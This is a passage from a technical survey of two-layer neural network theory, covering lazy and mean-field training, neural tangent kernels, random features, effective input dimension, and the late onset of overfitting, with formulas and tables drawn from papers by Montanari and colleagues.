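where the a_i start at order one and the w_i are unit vectors. With α = √N this is the familiar 1/√N scaling, in which each neuron barely moves and training is lazy. With α = 1 the output is a plain average over neurons, so they have to move by an amount of order one, however many there are. Researchers call this the mean-field scaling. Both choices have a limit as N grows, but only the first limit is a kernel method.

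An example with a single weight shows what α does. Let the output be α(w² − 1), with w = 1 at the start and a target value of 1. If α = 100, training moves w to 1.005 and the derivative of the output changes by 0.5%, so the linear approximation holds throughout training. If α = 1, w ends at 1.41 and the derivative grows by 41%.

### From the mean-field limit to a kernel

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, study stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample once. Every step takes a fresh sample and moves the weights slightly, by an amount proportional to the step size ε, to reduce the squared error on it. For large N and small ε, each neuron moves so as to increase

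E[(f⋆(x) − f(x)) · a σ(⟨w, x⟩)],

which measures how well its own output matches the network's current error. The neurons affect one another only through f, so the state of the network reduces to the distribution of (a, w) over neurons, and a partial differential equation describes how this distribution changes.

How many neurons does this description need? With the output weights a_i held fixed, the test errors of the network and of its limit differ over a training time T (that is, T/ε steps) by at most a constant times

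√(log N / N) + √(ε(D + log N)),

where D is the number of parameters per neuron. The constant grows exponentially with T but does not depend on the dimension. Earlier work had required N to be much larger than D. The step size does depend on the dimension, since ε must be well below 1/D. For d = 100 this means steps well below 0.01, and therefore well over 100 samples per unit of training time.

Mei and colleagues apply the bound to two classes of Gaussian inputs that have the same mean but different variances inside an unknown subspace. With a suitable activation and starting distribution, the network's error can be brought as close as desired to the smallest possible error using a fixed number of neurons and a number of samples proportional to the input dimension d. The theorem assumes a bounded activation, so it does not cover ReLU.

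The kernel limit appears when α is large. Let u_t = f⋆ − f be the error function at time t, with time measured in units 1/α² as long as before. Then

du_t(x)/dt = −E_{x′}[H_t(x, x′) u_t(x′)],

where H_t is the tangent kernel of the current weights, the average over neurons of the inner products of their derivatives at x and x′. Training is therefore always a kind of kernel regression, but with a kernel that changes as the neurons move. In these time units the neurons move at a speed of order 1/α. If α is large, the network can remove most of its error before H_t has changed much, and replacing H_t by the initial kernel H₀ gives the lazy approximation.

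With fixed output weights, the distance between the two error functions is at most a constant times D^(3/2) t²/α. The kernel approximation is thus most reliable early in training, and a hundredfold increase in α makes the period over which the bound guarantees a given accuracy ten times longer. A single training run can pass through the kernel regime and then the mean-field regime. The bound holds only if the initial output does not grow with α, which one can arrange by giving the a_i a mean close to zero. A large α also requires smaller steps, because with the same step size the function changes α² times as fast.

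### How wide a lazily trained network must be

For the neural-tangent model at finite width, Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, take inputs on the sphere and train only the first layer, which leaves Nd coefficients. No such model can fit n arbitrary labels if Nd is below n. They prove that it can fit them, with high probability, once Nd exceeds n by a power of log(Nd). In the same range, its test error differs from that of the infinite-width kernel by at most about

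(‖f⋆‖² + τ²) · √(n/(Nd)),

again up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and 10,000 samples, 1,000 neurons already supply ten parameters per sample, whereas a random-feature model with 1,000 neurons could not even interpolate. The bound is then still about 0.3 times the label variance, and Montanari and Zhong leave the best possible error term to future work.

The proof is harder than for random features because the d features of one neuron all share the factor σ′(⟨w, x⟩) and are not independent. The outcome is similar, though, with the same kind of extra ridge. For n well below d², the tangent model behaves like linear regression in which the bracket that multiplied d‖b‖² in the proportional regime is now

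(λ + Var σ′(G)) / (E σ′(G))².

For ReLU, σ′ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the bracket equals 1 at λ = 0, compared with 0.363 for random features. The tangent model therefore shrinks linear functions more. The earlier argument about the best ridge implies that, for a linear target and n proportional to d, the tangent model needs no explicit ridge once the signal variance exceeds the noise variance.

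In simulations with d = 20, the training error dropped sharply to zero as Nd passed n. The test error peaked at that point, then fell quickly to the test error of the infinite-width kernel. Montanari and Zhong also trained an actual two-layer network on a linear target. With a particular initialisation, its test error closely followed the predictions for the kernel and for linear regression.

A refined version of the earlier theorem on lazy training bounds the distance between such a trained network and the tangent model. Let γ = α/√N be the output factor, and suppose that the network's initial output is zero. After training to convergence, the distance from the smallest interpolating tangent fit is at most a constant times

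(1/γ) · √(n²/(Nd)) + (1/γ²) · √(n⁵/(Nd⁴)).

If d = 100, n = 1,000 and N = 1,000, and we ignore the constant, the two terms are 3.2 and 100 at γ = 1, far larger than a target of order one. At γ = 50 they add up to about 0.1. Making the bound small at γ = 1 would take many more than ten million neurons. Until someone improves this bound, the theory of the tangent model covers many widths at which nobody has shown that an ordinarily scaled network behaves like the tangent model.

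Lazy training loses almost none of the capacity to memorise that a network has when its weights move freely, as long as those weights are not extremely large. Montanari and Zhong show that a two-layer network with weights bounded by a power of d can fit random labels with a clear margin only if n is at most of order Nd log d. Lazy training does, however, lose the ability to choose features that suit the target.

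### Quadratic targets and limited width

That loss is easiest to calculate for quadratic functions. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, take Gaussian inputs and the target ⟨x, Bx⟩ plus a constant, where B is a symmetric d × d matrix. They allow unlimited data and keep r = N/d fixed as d grows, so that only the width limits accuracy. Let

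A = (tr B)² / (d‖B‖²),

where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A is the share of the target's variance that depends only on the length of x. For quadratic activations, the errors as fractions of the target's variance are

- random features: 1 − A·r/(1 + r),
- neural tangent: (1 − r)² + r(1 − r)A for r below 1, and 0 from r = 1 on,
- trained network: the sum of the squared eigenvalues of B after the first N, divided by ‖B‖².

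Their simulations used d = 450 and drew the eigenvalues of B from an exponential distribution, which gives A = 1/2. The formulas then give these errors:

| N/d | Random features | Neural tangent | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 1/2 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The simulated errors agreed closely with the formulas for all three models.

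Random features with N of order d learn only the part of the target that depends on the length of x, which is consistent with the staircase. Drawing the weights from a Gaussian with covariance proportional to B lowers the error, from 0.83 to 0.50 at N = d/2, but this requires knowing the target in advance.

A combination of tangent features is a quadratic form ⟨x, Mx⟩, where M can be any matrix for which the form is zero at every x perpendicular to all the initial weight vectors. At N = d/2, these x form a random subspace of dimension d/2, so the part of B that the model misses involves important and unimportant directions alike.

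The trained network computes Σ_i ⟨w_i, x⟩², or ⟨x, WWᵀx⟩ if the columns of W are the weight vectors. This matrix has rank at most N, so it is less flexible than M in one respect, but training can turn the w_i. The best approximation to B of rank N keeps its N largest eigenvalues. Gradient descent finds it because, once the constant term fits, each w_i moves in the direction

(B − WWᵀ)w_i.

While the weights are small, the component of w_i along each eigenvector of B grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. The neurons therefore turn towards the leading eigenvectors first, and growth along an eigenvector stops once WWᵀ accounts for it. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the loss curves downwards in some direction at every stationary point other than a global minimum, so gradient descent from a random start does not get stuck at these points.

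This proof assumes that B has no negative eigenvalues, that the output weights are fixed, and that training takes very small steps and continues indefinitely. It does not establish how many samples training needs. For inputs from two Gaussian classes with different covariances, Ghorbani and colleagues find the same ordering of the three models, but there they calculate the smallest error a network can reach and do not prove that training reaches it.

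For quadratic targets, the gap between the tangent model and the trained network closes at N = d. For cubic and higher-degree targets, tangent models with N of order d still fail, so Ghorbani and colleagues expect the gap to persist at larger widths.

### When a few directions carry the signal

Widening a network does not remove its kernel approximation's need for samples. A network with one hidden neuron learns a single-neuron target, σ(⟨w⋆, x⟩), from about d log d samples. For suitable activations and nearly isotropic inputs, kernel methods have a non-vanishing error on this target at any sample size polynomial in d. Yet several experiments before 2020 found that kernels could replace networks on real data with little loss in performance. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model that accounts for both findings.

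In their model, the target depends only on d₀ of the d input directions. Each of these signal directions has variance v, and each of the others has variance 1. Kernel regression then follows the staircase with d replaced by the effective dimension

d_eff = max(d₀, d/v).

This is, up to a factor of two, the total variance divided by v, the same ratio that governs power-law inputs. When v is large, the inputs themselves point the kernel towards the signal. In the simulations d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, so the cost of the quadratic part of a target varies enormously with v:

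| Variance v of the signal directions | d_eff | Order of samples for a quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 |
| 64 | 16 | 256 |

In the last row, the kernel does about as well as it would if the signal directions were known in advance. A network whose neurons all lie in the signal subspace needs a width that depends only on d₀, whatever v is. This part of the theory shows that good weights exist, but not that training finds them.

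In simulations, Ghorbani and colleagues compared trained networks of 4,096 neurons with the infinite-width tangent kernel, using 50 to 100,000 samples. The networks' error was much lower and depended less on v, but it still rose as v fell, which the theory does not explain. The kernel's error curves for different v nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d_eff.

When the inputs' effective dimension d_eff is smaller than d, only about N·d_eff of the Nd parameters in a neural-tangent model help to fit the target. A random-features model with the same number of parameters therefore does better. On isotropic inputs, the two models fit polynomials of the same degree when they have equal numbers of parameters.

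### Image experiments from 2020

Most of the variance in photographs lies in the low spatial frequencies, and presumably much of the information that determines the label does too. If kernels do well on images because of these two properties, disturbing either one should hurt kernels more than it hurts networks. Ghorbani and colleagues tested both predictions on small image sets.

Ghorbani and colleagues first added noise to the high frequencies of training and test images, which makes the inputs more isotropic. On the original images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, the two-layer network, the finite-width linearised models and their kernels all had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernels and linearised models lost accuracy faster than the network. They repeated the test on greyscale images from two classes of CIFAR-10, airplanes and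 cats. The network was more accurate than the tangent kernel by 0.6 percentage points on the original images and by 4.5 points when the noise was three times as large as the image.

The second test removed information from the low frequencies. They replaced those components with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and covariance, so the high-variance directions remained but no longer helped to predict the label. On CIFAR-10 they compared a five-layer convolutional network with the tangent kernel of the same architecture:

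| Images | Network accuracy | Kernel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.7% | 77.6% |
| Lowest 1.5% of frequencies replaced | 84.7% | 58.2% |

The network lost 3 points and the kernel lost 19. This fits the theory, because the kernel's largest eigenvalues still correspond to functions of components that are now noise, while a network can learn to ignore those components. Fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern.

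The second experiment is more persuasive because a small change to the images produced a large difference. But the kernel was already ten points behind on the original CIFAR-10 images, and the model with a few signal directions does not separate the part of that gap due to learned features from the part due to other effects of convolutional training. The networks were also small, with about seven million weights in the convolutional case, and trained without data augmentation. The results are evidence about a mechanism, but they are too old and too small in scale to measure the gap for current systems.

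### Learning first, overfitting later

The mean-field theorem uses each sample once, so it cannot describe overfitting. Lazy theory describes overfitting but leaves out feature learning. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyse overfitting and feature learning in one calculation. They train the network on the same n samples throughout, with noisy labels that depend on one direction of a Gaussian input. The ratio n/(Nd) stays fixed. In their main example it is 0.3, which gives the network more than three parameters per sample.

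Starting from the mean-field scaling, they find three stages:

1. During a time of order 1, the network learns the target direction. Training and test error fall together.
2. Between times of order 1 and order N, the training error falls slowly while the test error stays roughly constant.
3. From times of order N on, the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data.

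Montanari and Urbani call the last stage feature unlearning. It starts late because the output weights a_i take a long time to become large enough to fit noise. By a theorem of Bartlett, a two-layer network can fit pure noise of standard deviation τ only if the average |a_i| is at least of order τ√(n/d), which is of order τ√N here. The a_i start at order one and, once they begin to grow, increase roughly like t/√N, so they reach √N only when t is of order N. Wider networks therefore overfit later, even though they have more parameters.

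If the network instead starts in the lazy regime, with initial output weights γ₀√N, it learns the best linear approximation to the target within a time of order 1/N, as the kernel theory predicts for n of order d. Over times of order 1, the first-layer weights move a long way, but perpendicular to the target direction. The training error falls, but the test error does not change. Large weight movements therefore do not prove that a network is learning useful features.

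The test error on this plateau is the variance of the target's nonlinear part plus γ₀²μ⋆², so a larger initial scale makes predictions worse. The network already interpolates at this stage if γ₀ exceeds a threshold proportional to the combined standard deviation of the label noise and the target's nonlinear part, which again act together as noise. Below the threshold, γ = α/√N must grow before the network can interpolate, which takes a time of order N.

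The calculation uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, and replaces each sample's error, viewed as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function. It is not a full proof, but two simpler rigorous results support the conclusion that overfitting starts late. In simulations with d = 200, two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent behaved much as predicted. Montanari and Urbani expect a similar separation of times when the target depends on several directions. But learning those directions can take time that grows with log d, a case their analysis does not cover.

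### Two uses of the kernel theory

Researchers disagree about how much kernel models explain, partly because they want to explain different things. Misiakiewicz and Montanari value the linear theory because it explains how models can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. They also cite experiments in which it described the behaviour of real trained networks in some settings.

The case against the kernel approximation is that lazy training results from how the network is parametrised. Misiakiewicz and Montanari themselves stress that infinite width does not force lazy training, and that other infinite-width limits can do better. A fixed-kernel theory also cannot explain why a network needs far fewer samples than a kernel method to learn a target with hidden low-dimensional structure. The power-law error rates for random features have the same limitation, because they assume that the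 eigenvalues stay fixed during training.

Montanari and Urbani's results partly reconcile the two positions. In their model, a network can learn features that no fixed kernel has, but if training continues until it interpolates noisy labels, it ends with the test error of a kernel method. Kernel theory then describes the end of training, after the network has passed its best test error. How much this matters in practice depends on how long people train. A network trained on each example only once has almost no gap between training and test error, so interpolation is not the phenomenon to explain in that case.
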